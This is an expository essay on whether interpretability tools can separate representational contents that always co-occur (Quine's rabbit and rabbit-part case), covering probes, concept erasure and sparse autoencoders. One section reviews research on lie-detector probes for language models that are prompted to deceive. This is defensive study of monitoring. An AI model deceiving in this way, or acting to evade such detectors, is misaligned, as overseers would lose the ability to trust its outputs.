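# Whether interventions inside neural networks can separate contents that always occur together

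## Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages: the problem and the tools

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts on examples until the program does its task well. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers it computes between input and output stand for. Interpretability researchers study the insides of trained networks to find out, and they often report their findings as claims about content, meaning what an internal state represents. For example, they may conclude that one part of an image model represents curves, or that one part of a language model represents the Golden Gate Bridge.

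Claims of this kind run into an old difficulty from the philosophy of language. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also joined rabbit parts and a brief stage of a rabbit's life. A state that responds to the first also responds to the others, so it is unclear what would make it a representation of rabbits in particular. Willard Van Orman Quine raised this difficulty in *Word and Object* (1960) about words in a foreign language, where the evidence was what people said and did. Someone who studies a neural network has more evidence, since she can inspect and change every internal number, but it is not obvious that this helps resolve the difficulty.

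### The linguist and the rabbit

Quine imagines a linguist translating the language of a people no outsider has met, without the help of an interpreter or a related language. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test the guess, he asks "Gavagai?" in different situations and notes whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither.

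Quine defined this evidence exactly. The *affirmative stimulus meaning* of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, is the class of all stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it. A visual stimulation is a pattern of light on the eye that unfolds over some short period. A stimulation *s* prompts assent, rather than merely accompanying it, only if there is some stimulation *s′* such that the speaker would dissent when asked after *s′*, and would then assent when asked again after *s*. The negative stimulus meaning is defined in the same way, with assent and dissent swapped, and the full stimulus meaning is the pair. Because these definitions cover what the speaker would do, the classes include stimulations that nobody will ever receive. The linguist therefore has, in principle, unlimited data of one kind, the speaker's verdict on every possible input.

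Even these data do not settle what "gavagai" applies to. It might apply to rabbits, whole animals that last for some years. It might instead apply to undetached rabbit parts, meaning anything less than the whole animal that is still joined to the rest, such as an ear, a paw or the front half. The parts must be undetached because a detached part, such as a rabbit's foot on a key ring, can be present without a rabbit. Or the word might apply to rabbit stages, brief slices of a rabbit's life, such as the animal during one particular second. Quine added stranger candidates, including the single scattered object that consists of all the world's rabbits. On all these readings, the speaker would assent and dissent in the same situations. Pointing does not help either, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it and a stage of it.

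Quine saw that the linguist could try to go further by pointing twice and asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?", or by asking how many gavagais there are. The answers could help because a rabbit that sits on a lawn all afternoon is one rabbit but many stages. But to ask the question, the linguist must already have translated "same", and a native phrase that one translator renders as "is the same as" another could render as "is a stage of the same animal as". Quine held that each translator could make the rest of the dictionary fit, and concluded that about such a choice there is not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about".

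### What cannot come apart, and what merely has not

It is easy to misstate how the candidates are related. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" are true of different things. An ear is an undetached rabbit part and is not a rabbit, and one rabbit on the lawn brings with it a great many parts. Rabbit stages are not rabbits either. The necessary connection concerns presence: in any possible situation, there is a rabbit if and only if there is an undetached rabbit part. With R for "is a rabbit", P for "is an undetached rabbit part" and □ for "necessarily",

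□(∃x Rx ↔ ∃x Px) is true, while ∀x(Rx ↔ Px) is false.

White calls this relation "necessary coincidence" in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*. Contents that stand in it necessarily co-occur, meaning that nothing could present one without presenting the other.

"Triangular" and "trilateral" are harder to separate than "rabbit" and "rabbit part". A closed figure with straight sides is triangular if it has three angles and trilateral if it has three sides. Any such figure has as many sides as angles, so the two terms are necessarily true of exactly the same things. Someone who counts the triangular figures on a page must therefore get the same total as someone who counts the trilateral ones, so counting can't help separate the two terms as it can with rabbits and rabbit parts, whose totals differ.

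Most confusions in machine learning are milder. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), created one on purpose. They trained a simple classifier to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, using twenty pictures chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On sixty further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the image, regardless of what the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky on snow "wolf". At that point, 12 of the 27 students mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using. After they also saw which regions of each image had driven the prediction, 25 did.

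So people can overlook the evidence, but ordinary inputs do provide it. One photograph of a wolf on grass is enough to show that the classifier does not track wolves. Wolves and snow are contingently correlated contents, meaning that they occur together in the available data but some new input could separate them. No photograph could separate rabbits from their parts in this way, because no photograph could show a rabbit without parts.

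Whether two terms apply to the same things is a separate question from whether an input could separate them, as Quine's own example shows. Americans once had a five-cent coin that they called an Indian nickel after the head on one side and a buffalo nickel after the animal on the other. Every such coin was both, but a forger could strike a coin with the head on the front and a different design on the back, and a novice who examined it would assent to "Indian nickel" and not to "buffalo nickel".

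| Pair | Do the terms apply to the same things? | Could some input present one without the other? |
|---|---|---|
| rabbit / undetached rabbit part | no | no |
| triangular / trilateral | yes, necessarily | no |
| Indian nickel / buffalo nickel | yes, as it happens | yes, a forged coin |
| wolf / snow | no | yes, a wolf on grass |

Writers on AI sometimes confuse these rows. Demichelis, in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2024), says the wolf classifier faces Quine's problem, and lists a rabbit's ears, whiskers or head among the things "gavagai" might mean. But photographs can separate visible ears from visible rabbits, since an ear may stick up out of long grass while the rest of the animal is hidden, and a rabbit may face away with its ears flat. The general term "undetached rabbit part" is harder to rule out, because it applies to something in the scene whenever a rabbit is there,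 however little of the rabbit shows. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014), a study of how learners choose among many candidate meanings for a word, correctly takes Quine's concern to be with rival meanings that always apply to the same stimuli as the true one. More examples would never eliminate such rivals.

### A claim about all the physical facts

Quine deliberately confined himself to public behaviour. He wrote that looking deep into the speaker's head would be "inappropriate even if feasible", because he was interested in usage that a community teaches and can check. Later in the same chapter he allowed that a bilingual person may have a private scheme for matching sentences across two languages, and that this scheme may be "somehow in his nerves". But he argued that a second bilingual could have a conflicting scheme and still speak each language in just the same way. What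 a particular internal state represents is a different question, and none of this shows that looking inside would be useless for answering it.

Other philosophers have made the stronger claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016; May 2026 revision) presents it through a Martian who knows every physical fact about Earth. According to the argument, the Martian still could not tell whether people are thinking about rabbits or about undetached rabbit parts. If that is right, no fact about brains, behaviour or surroundings settles which of these people are thinking about, and neither does any fact about a state's functional role, meaning what causes it and what it causes.

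White argues that neither causes alone nor a history of selection can determine whether a state represents rabbits, rabbit stages or undetached rabbit parts. All three have equivalent effects on the senses, so the theory that a state represents whatever causes it cannot favour one of them. White finds the same problem in the theory that a state represents whatever evolution, or some other selection process, preserved it for detecting, because the history of selection is itself a history of causes. If a mechanism survived because it detected rabbits, it survived just as much because it detected undetached rabbit parts.

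This reasoning is strong, but it concerns the links between a state and the outside world, and much less how the state is built or what the rest of the system does with it. A conclusion about every physical fact requires a further premise, which Pautz finds poorly supported in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*. He examines the version of the argument by the philosophers George Graham, Terence Horgan and John Tienson, and objects that physicalists have offered many answers to Quine, but these three neither give a reason why all such answers must fail nor refute each one.

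There could be a fact of the matter even if the Martian could not tell what it was. Quine accepted that there is no such fact. Graham, Horgan and Tienson think there is one and that conscious experience fixes it, a view called phenomenal intentionality. A physicalist can reply to both that the Martian has overlooked something, perhaps in how the state itself is organised.

For human thinkers, this dispute has mostly been limited to imagined cases, because nobody can record every variable in a brain, let alone set each one at will. An experimenter studying a neural network can come fairly close to the Martian's position. She can read the network's trained parameters and its intermediate results for any input, and if she trained the network herself, she also has the training data. Unlike the Martian, who only observes, she can also set any internal variable to a value she chooses and see what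 follows. Some of the relevant facts still lie outside the machine, such as the history that connects the training photographs to actual rabbits, and having all the numbers doesn't mean she understands them. Still, she can test much of what the Martian argument says about internal organisation.

The question also arises for AI, where the available evidence is often only what a model writes. Like Quine's linguist, people must then judge what the speaker means without looking inside it. *Concept Alignment* (2024) asks whether an AI's use of English is enough to convince people that it means the same by the words as they do, and cites Quine's argument as a reason for doubt.

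### Layers, directions and vehicles

A network computes in layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit computes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier layers and applies a simple function to the result. The values the units take for a given input are the network's activations. In a layer with *n* units, the activations form a list h = (h₁, …, hₙ), or a point in a space with *n* dimensions. A direction in that space is a list v of *n* numbers, scaled to length one, and the product h·v = h₁v₁ + … + hₙvₙ measures how far the activations extend along it. A single neuron corresponds to the direction with a one in that neuron's place and zeros elsewhere.

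Directions matter because single neurons may not encode individual attributes. As Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), early work on image classifiers suggested that single neurons encode attributes such as red or a vertical edge. Many researchers now suspect that larger models encode an attribute as a direction across many neurons, and that a layer holds many of these directions at nearly right angles to one another.

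Williams and colleagues also warn that people in the field use the word "feature" both for something inside a model, such as a neuron or a direction, and for something in the input, such as a curve. Philosophers have separate words for the two. The *vehicle* is the item inside the model that carries a content, and the *content* is what the vehicle represents, for example rabbits. Only the vehicle takes part in the computation and has a location and a measurable size in the network.

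Four methods supply most of the evidence about vehicles and their contents.

**Probes.** A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. To train one, a researcher runs the network on many pictures, stores the activations h at one layer for each, and labels each picture y = 1 if it contains a rabbit and y = 0 if it does not. She then looks for weights w and a constant b that bring σ(w·h + b) close to y, where the function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. She tests the probe on pictures kept out of the training set to see whether it has found something general. Probing does not change the network. Because the researcher chooses the labels, she can use a probe to test only for properties she thought to label.

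**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a second, smaller model that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns at the same time. For each h it produces strengths f₁, …, fₘ, none of them negative and most of them zero, so that h is approximately b + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ. Here the d's are the dictionary's directions, b is a constant, and *m* is usually much larger than *n*. Training typically minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty that grows with the strengths:

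‖h − (b + Σ fⱼdⱼ)‖² + λ Σ fⱼ

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. From here on, "feature" means a direction dⱼ together with its strength fⱼ. A feature is a candidate vehicle, but the training procedure does not determine whether it has a content, or which content it has.

**Feature labels.** An SAE's features are initially identified only by number. A feature label is a short description of what a feature is taken to represent, such as "rabbits". A person or a language model usually writes the label by looking at the inputs on which the feature is most active, sometimes alongside inputs on which it is inactive, and describing what the active ones have in common. A common way to check a label is to give it to someone who has not seen the activations and have them predict how strongly the feature will activate on new inputs. The label scores higher when these predictions are closer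 to the actual activations.

**Activation patching.** The methods so far observe the network as it runs. In an intervention, the experimenter sets an internal variable to a chosen value, whatever the input, and records what changes downstream. Activation patching takes this value from another run. Suppose she runs an image model on a picture of a rabbit in a field, then on a picture of the same field empty. She repeats the second run, but replaces the activations at one layer with those from the first, and checks whether the output moves towards "rabbit". She can also patch a single direction, given by a unit vector v. If h is the activation from the empty field and h* the one from the rabbit picture, she replaces h with h + ((h* − h)·v)v, which copies the component along v and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

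These methods bear on two similar-sounding questions. The *vehicle question* is whether a network has one vehicle or two when an observer can describe two contents. The *content question is* which content a given vehicle has. Answering one does not answer the other. A network might have two vehicles for rabbits, such as an early one that feeds a later one, and none for rabbit parts. If it has only one vehicle that responds to rabbits, we can still ask whether that vehicle represents rabbits or undetached rabbit parts, or whether nothing about it settles which.

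Interventions have an obvious advantage over the linguist's method on the vehicle question. Even if two contents cannot occur separately in the world, their vehicles in a machine may be separable, because an experimenter can switch off one direction and leave another on. The philosopher Elliott Sober imagined a simple machine of this sort for triangles. Suppose two directions in an image model are both active on every picture of a rabbit and on no other picture. If switching off the first changed the model's count of animals, and switching off the second changed only where it drew their outlines, the experimenter would have good evidence of two vehicles, but she would still have to argue that one represents rabbits and the other their parts.

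## What probes can read from a network's activity

Researchers usually try probing first because it needs only stored activations and a list of labels. The labels also limit what probing can show.

### Training a probe

For N pictures with activations hᵢ and labels yᵢ, a linear probe gives the probabilities pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The researcher chooses w and b to minimise the average *cross-entropy loss*:

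L(w, b) = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

The loss is highest for confident mistakes. With logarithms to base 2, the loss on a picture is about 0.014 bits if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, and about 6.6 bits if it gives it 0.01. Training starts from arbitrary weights and changes w in small steps, each proportional to −Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)hᵢ, so a picture changes the weights more when the probe's prediction for it is badly wrong.

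Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, calls a probe successful if its average loss on held-out inputs falls below some threshold. She connects this to *mutual information*, the amount by which learning the activations h reduces uncertainty about a property Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before seeing the activations h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss L can't be lower than H(Z | h), so the mutual information is at least H(Z) − L. If half the pictures contain rabbits, H(Z) is one bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the label. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an arbitrarily powerful probe would measure the mutual information.

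A network's activity can carry information without representing it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, imagine throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. The ripples carry the information, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Interventions are needed to test whether a network uses the information a probe can decode.

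### One hundred photographs, two questions

Two researchers label the same 100 photographs, 50 of which contain rabbits. One records whether each photograph contains a rabbit, as r₁, …, r₁₀₀, and the other records whether it contains an undetached rabbit part, as u₁, …, u₁₀₀. A scene contains a rabbit if and only if it contains an undetached rabbit part, so rᵢ = uᵢ for every photograph.

The loss depends on the labels only through these numbers. So for every choice of w and b,

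L(w, b; r) = L(w, b; u).

If the two researchers start from the same weights, every training step is the same, so the "rabbit probe" and the "rabbit-part probe" end up identical except in name. Their accuracy is also the same, because the probes make the same predictions and the researchers check them against the same answers. Mutual information depends only on how often each label occurs with each pattern of activations, so I(R; h) = I(U; h).

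This result holds whether or not the probe is linear, whichever layer it reads, however many photographs are used and however the network works inside. A network might have one direction for rabbits and another for their parts, both active on the same 50 photographs. Training would settle on whichever direction, or mixture of the two, best predicted the labels, and both researchers would get the same probe.

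The derivation also applies to wolves and snow if a probe learns only from pictures that contain both or neither. But a new picture that contains only one of them would make the two lists of labels differ. Researchers have since refined probing in several ways that help with cases like this one by breaking up coincidences in the data.

### Control tasks and new test data

One worry about probes is that a flexible one may learn the task for itself, by memorising which inputs go with which labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes had to tag each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of an early language model called ELMo. For the *control task*, they gave each vocabulary word a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. A probe can get these tags right only by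 recognising the word and memorising its tag. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A more flexible probe with one hidden layer scored almost the same on parts of speech, 97.3%, but it scored 92.8% on the control task. Its selectivity was only 4.5, so its high accuracy on parts of speech was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

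For the rabbit photographs, a comparable control might assign a random label to each type of background, such as lawns, hutches and roads. Because the labels are random, they don't depend on whether the researcher has rabbits or rabbit parts in mind. Both terms in the subtraction are then the same for the two probes, and so is the selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That goes too far when two properties have the same labels, because high selectivity can show that the probe isn't just memorising but not which of the two properties the representation encodes.

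More recent controls target particular confounders. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed in a patching experiment. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the reasoning a state came from. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than position. The test was possible because states at the same position vary in whether they succeed, whereas every photograph of a rabbit also shows rabbit parts.

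Testing on new kinds of data has the same limit. Sharkey and colleagues recommend test data that differ from the training data in ways that matter for the task, because a probe with so many activations to draw on can easily learn an accidental correlation. A rabbit probe that fails on white rabbits in snow has probably learned something about brown fur. But both researchers will still give any new picture the same label.

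### What a truth probe tracks

The same problem has practical consequences for lie detection. Several groups have trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, and some have described this as reading the model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected. As Williams and colleagues recount, they found that existing probes generalised badly, and they argued that a state must also drive suitable behaviour to count as a belief. Negation was one of the obstacles they raised. A probe that sorts true statements from false ones but fails when they contain "not" must have learned something that only coincided with truth in its training examples.

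Their criticism led other researchers to build better datasets, and the results since have been mixed. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) confirms that truth probes for medical questions can fail on negated statements. They also fail when the questions come from a different collection, even if both collections consist of exam questions, but changing the style of language has little effect. So these probes detect something more general than phrasing, but it doesn't always match truth.

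*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) identifies some possible confounders, including how likely a statement is and whether the model is complying with its instructions. In one of its datasets, every truthful answer came from a model with its default instructions and every false answer came from a model told to play a character who gets facts wrong. A probe could score perfectly by detecting only which instructions the model had. When the researchers paired the same character's instructions with both true and false answers, several earlier probes failed. A probe trained to avoid such confounders still scored at least 0.9 in all three models tested.

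*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) provides the closest parallel to the rabbit photographs. Its probes are trained on contexts where the prescribed answer, the one the model is supposed to give, is also the true one. A probe for truth and a probe for the prescribed answer therefore have the same training labels, and the paper concludes that they "are one fitted probe". In deceptive contexts, the model is supposed to give the false one of two possible answers, so the two labels are opposite. The usual score for such probes, AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Swapping the positives and negatives turns a score of *a* into 1 − *a*, so the probe's scores for truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to one. A probe that tracks the prescribed answer will therefore score below chance as a truth detector, even if the activations still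 encode which answer is true.

This helps explain an earlier report in which truth probes scored 0.374 on models prompted to deceive. The paper shows that a linear probe can still recover the truth from such a model, so the score is not evidence that the model no longer encodes it. Deceptive contexts separate truth from what usually accompanies it, just as a picture of a wolf on grass separates wolves from snow. No comparable case separates rabbits from undetached rabbit parts.

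### Erasing one content and keeping the other

Researchers might be able to separate two contents by deleting one of them, even when they can't do so by observation. In *concept erasure*, they try to remove the information about one property from a network's activations and keep the rest. In a well-known method called iterative null-space projection (INLP), the researcher trains a linear probe and removes the direction it relies on, replacing each activation vector h with h − (h·ŵ)ŵ, where ŵ is the probe's weight vector w scaled to length one. She then trains a new probe on what is left, removes its direction too, and continues until no linear probe does better than chance. If the network then gets worse at its task, she may conclude that it was using the property.

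Millière and Buckner describe the projection as preserving unrelated information. Harding sees no reason to expect that. She considers a language model that must choose between "waves" and "wave" after "The man with the children". A researcher suspects that the model relies on whether each noun is singular or plural, erases that information, and finds that the model now gives the two verb forms roughly equal probability, as she predicted. But the erasure may also have scrambled the model's information about the structure of the sentence, and the model may have needed that instead. Harding's general point is that INLP will disturb a second property whenever the probes for the two properties rely on overlapping directions. For a second probe with weights v, the arithmetic is short:

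v·h′ = v·h − (h·ŵ)(v·ŵ)

The second probe's output stays the same only if v is at right angles to ŵ. This is why Williams and colleagues read Harding as showing that INLP can't distinguish a hypothesised content from a confounding one.

With rabbits and rabbit parts, v and w are the same list of numbers, so they overlap completely. By Harding's standard, a good erasure must make every successful probe for the target property less certain and leave the predictions of every successful probe for any other property roughly unchanged. She counts only probes that are plausible stand-ins for how the rest of the network reads the activations. Exactly the same probes are successful for "a rabbit is present" and for "an undetached rabbit part is present", so no erasure can meet both requirements. It would have to make these probes less certain while leaving their predictions roughly unchanged.

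Harding allows that when two properties are correlated in the training data, an inability to control for one of them may show that it is "genuinely indeterminate" which one the activations represent. That inference is doubtful when the properties always occur together. Their labels are then identical, so controlling for one would be impossible even in a network that represented each one separately. The failure is therefore not evidence that the content is indeterminate, or that the network represents one property rather than the other.

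*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) addresses a different problem but gives a relevant example, in which a network stores a yes-or-no label y twice, so that h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. If a researcher erases that copy, a new probe can read the second one just as well. Jiang found the same pattern in small trained models. In one, a probe's accuracy was 0.987 before its direction was removed and 0.988 after the probe was retrained. If one copy represented rabbits and the other represented rabbit parts, the labels would not distinguish them. INLP would delete both, because it repeats the removal until neither is left, though it removes only what a linear probe can find.

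Other recent work has made the cost of erasing correlated properties clearer.

- *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) states the aim in terms of mutual information: the new activations should carry almost none about the erased concept and as much as possible about the original activations. For two concepts with identical labels, this is one aim and not two.
- *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) notes evidence that linear methods also remove information the task needs.
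- *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) moves beyond linear methods, but finds that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible if the information to be kept itself reveals the concept.
- *MANCE* (2026) tests erasure on 40 attributes of faces in photographs, and checks the damage to the five attributes most correlated with each target as well as the five least correlated. Erasing "male" without harming its closest correlates is hard because they are partial proxies for it.

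An undetached rabbit part is a complete proxy for a rabbit, because one is present whenever the other is. Better methods can reduce the damage to partial proxies, but in this case everything they would need to preserve is also a target.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) raises a separate objection to Harding, arguing that her criteria lose generality by tying representation to a particular task. Her argument about erasure stands even if that objection is right.

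### Two phrases in a language model

A photograph can't show a rabbit without its parts, but a sentence can contain the word "rabbit" without the phrase "undetached rabbit part". A researcher could therefore label a language model's activations for the two expressions 1 and 0 and train a probe to tell them apart. The probe would almost certainly succeed because the expressions consist of different words, so its success wouldn't show that the model distinguishes their contents. Hewitt and Liang's control task showed how much a linear probe can do with the identity of a word alone.

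The probe's accuracy is evidence of two vehicles, one for each expression, but it does not show what either refers to. The activations, and therefore the probe's accuracy, would be the same whether the state for "rabbit" referred to rabbits or to rabbit stages. Similarly, Quine's linguist could hear that "gavagai" sounded different from other native expressions, but this did not help him translate it.

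Even if the model has a separate state for "undetached rabbit part", its state for "rabbit" could still refer to rabbit parts, because two different states can refer to the same thing. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, mentions that attempts to locate facts inside a language model seem to find "cheese" and "fromage" handled quite separately, although both words refer to cheese. And if having a separate state did rule out rabbit parts, rabbit stages would remain a candidate. Harding makes the related point that knowing that language models can represent the world isn't enough to determine which features of it they represent.

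### Labels that do differ

The derivation with 100 photographs assumes that each photograph has a single label, which records only whether something is present. A researcher can avoid this assumption by dividing each photograph into patches and giving each patch two labels, one for whether it contains a whole rabbit and one for whether it contains an undetached rabbit part. A patch that shows only an ear would get 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Work on a network trained to play the board game Othello is a precedent for such detailed labels. As Chalmers describes, researchers used probes to read off what was on each square of the board.

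She could also use counts as labels. Two rabbits on a lawn get the label 2 if she counts rabbits, and 12 if she counts only their ears and paws. In either case r and u differ, so the two probes can differ in their weights and accuracy, and tests of counting and location become worth running. This doesn't work for triangular and trilateral figures, because every patch that contains a whole triangular figure also contains a whole trilateral one.

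## What sparse autoencoders recover when two features always occur together

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained on a network's activations without labels, so it avoids the difficulty that made the rabbit probe and the rabbit-part probe identical. Suppose a network has two vehicles that are both active on every picture of a rabbit and on no other picture. We can't tell from labels for presence that there are two, but an SAE might find both, depending on what its training minimises.

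### When one direction costs less than two

Training typically minimises the squared error of the reconstruction b + Σ fⱼdⱼ plus the penalty λ Σ fⱼ. The sum Σ fⱼ is the *L1 norm* of the strengths that describe the activations h. Every direction dⱼ must have length one. Otherwise, training could double the length of every direction and halve every strength, which would halve the L1 norm without changing the reconstruction.

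An SAE may learn different directions from the ones the network uses to build its activations. A *component* here means a direction the network uses. An SAE recovers a component when it learns a feature that points in the same direction.

Consider a layer with two units and two components, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1), with strengths z₁ and z₂. On every picture of a rabbit, z₁ = z₂ = 3. On all other pictures, which are the majority, both strengths are zero, and the best value for the constant b is zero too. The activations for a rabbit are then

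h = 3a₁ + 3a₂ = (3, 3).

An SAE whose features are a₁ and a₂ reconstructs this perfectly with an L1 penalty of 3 + 3 = 6. An SAE with the single direction (1/√2, 1/√2) also reconstructs it perfectly, with a penalty of 3√2, or about 4.24, so its loss is lower. An SAE that minimized the loss would have one feature for the network's two components.

The length of z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ is less than z₁ + z₂ whenever a₁ and a₂ point in different directions, even if they aren't at right angles. Dorrell (2026) concludes more generally, in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, that whenever an input activates two features, a single feature pointing in the direction of that input's activations would fit them equally well with a lower L1 penalty. An SAE with enough spare features could keep lowering its penalty this way until it had one feature for every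 direction in which the data lie.

The result changes if the two components are still on only for rabbits, and always together, but their strengths vary independently between 1 and 3. The activations for rabbit pictures now fill a square from (1, 1) to (3, 3), and no single direction can reconstruct them all. The merged direction gets no closer to (3, 1) than (2, 2), which is a squared error of 2. If λ is small, two features do better than one. But the cheapest pair that reconstructs everything is not a₁ and a₂. It is

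d₁ = (3, 1)/√10 and d₂ = (1, 3)/√10,

the two outermost directions in the data. Every point in the square is a sum of these two with no negative strengths, and the cost is always √10/4 times the cost with the true components, or about 79% of it. For (3, 1), it falls from 4 to 3.16. The SAE would correctly show that the activations vary in two ways, but it would get both directions wrong.

The autoencoder would recover a₁ and a₂ correctly if each component were sometimes on without the other. Activations such as (3, 0) and (0, 3) would then occur, and the outermost directions would be a₁ and a₂. It would also recover them if both components were on in every picture, with or without a rabbit. Training could then set b to (1, 1), and after subtracting b, each strength would vary from 0 to 2 independently of the other.

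Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts are always present together, but that doesn't determine whether an SAE would find one feature or two. If a network had a separate vehicle for each, one might become stronger when more parts are visible while the other stayed the same, and an SAE could then find two features. If the two strengths rose and fell in proportion, it would most likely find one. A single feature for rabbits is therefore weak evidence that the network has only one vehicle for both.

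### Conditions for recovery

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose a theory of what SAEs find. They hypothesize that a network builds its activations from M directions, that at most K of them are active on any input, and that no small group of them comes close to cancelling out. They prove that, under this hypothesis, any exact description of the activations with the same M and K must use the same directions, though it may list them in a different order. No exact description can have a smaller K, and one with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K of them on some input.

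The theorem requires the components to be *K-rich*. This means that for every set of K components, the strengths on inputs where nothing outside the set is on must not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional slices of the space of possible strengths. Two components that always occur together violate this condition. If a set includes the rabbit component but not the rabbit-part component, then the rabbit-part component is off whenever nothing outside the set is on, so the rabbit component must be off too. The strengths on these inputs therefore all fit into one slice, where the rabbit component's strength is zero. The violation remains even if the two strengths vary independently, as in the example where the SAE found the wrong pair.

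Real SAEs often have fewer features than the network has components, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues address this with what they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which component i is on, and let T(m) be the total of these shares for all but the m most common components. If an SAE with m features comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, it recovers every component for which

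pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C depends on neither m nor M. In short, it recovers the common components first. The proof assumes that the strengths spread over their whole range, and that for every pair of components there is at least some fixed chance ρ > 0 that one is off when the other is on. To explain why they need an assumption of this kind, the researchers remark that nobody could disentangle two components that occurred together on exactly the same inputs.

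Their informal example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and has room for only a few words. The word "sidewalktree" would save space. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would need something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which is no shorter than having separate words for the two. Separate words are worthwhile because the tree sometimes appears alone. Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts never occur apart (ρ is zero), so this reason for separate words doesn't apply to them.

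Peng and colleagues tested predictions of the theory on two large models that turn texts into lists of numbers, using SAEs of nine sizes from 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger one. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. Some features in the smaller SAEs were mixtures, which the researchers call molecules. One responded to both mathematical transforms and the Transformers toy franchise, and the largest SAE had separate features for the two.

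This is good evidence that many common features are more than accidents of one training run. But a larger SAE could separate the two kinds of "transform" because many texts mention one without the other. If two components had always occurred together at equal strength, a merged direction would have been the best choice for an SAE of any size, and it would have passed the tests as a stable feature.

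Two other results from 2026 lead to the same condition. Dorrell works out what an optimal dictionary must look like, without assuming anything about how the network built its activations. The angle between any two of the dictionary's features must suit the strengths that each takes while the other is off. If one feature is never on while the other is off, its only such strength is zero, and the requirement can be met only if the two directions are identical. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when two training runs must give nearly the same dictionary and the same strengths. Their theorem assumes that, for any given feature, two inputs drawn at random will sometimes share that feature and no other. A feature that always occurs with another can't satisfy this, because the inputs would share both.

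Dorrell's condition also limits what a researcher can infer from a finished dictionary. He checked about 14 million pairs of features in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model, and found none that broke the condition on the kind of text used in training. Some pairs broke it on French text and on computer code, where one feature in the pair was never on without the other. If the objective excludes such pairs from an optimal dictionary, a researcher who finds none learns little about whether the network has components that always occur together.

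### When the dependence runs one way

Many components are on only when a more general component is also on. For example, a network's component for labradors might never be on without its component for dogs, while the dog component is often on alone. The more general component is the *parent* and the more specific one is the *child*.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested such a pair in *A is for Absorption*. They made artificial activations from four components at right angles, each with strength 1 when on, and trained an SAE with four features. When the components were independent, the SAE recovered all four. They then let one component (the child) come on only when another (the parent) was on. The SAE still learned the parent's direction, but that feature switched off whenever the child was on, and the child's feature pointed along the sum of the two components. The arithmetic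 is the same as for the merged rabbit direction: when both components are on, separate features add 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty, while one combined feature adds √2, about 1.41. The researchers call this effect *absorption* because the child's feature has absorbed the parent's direction.

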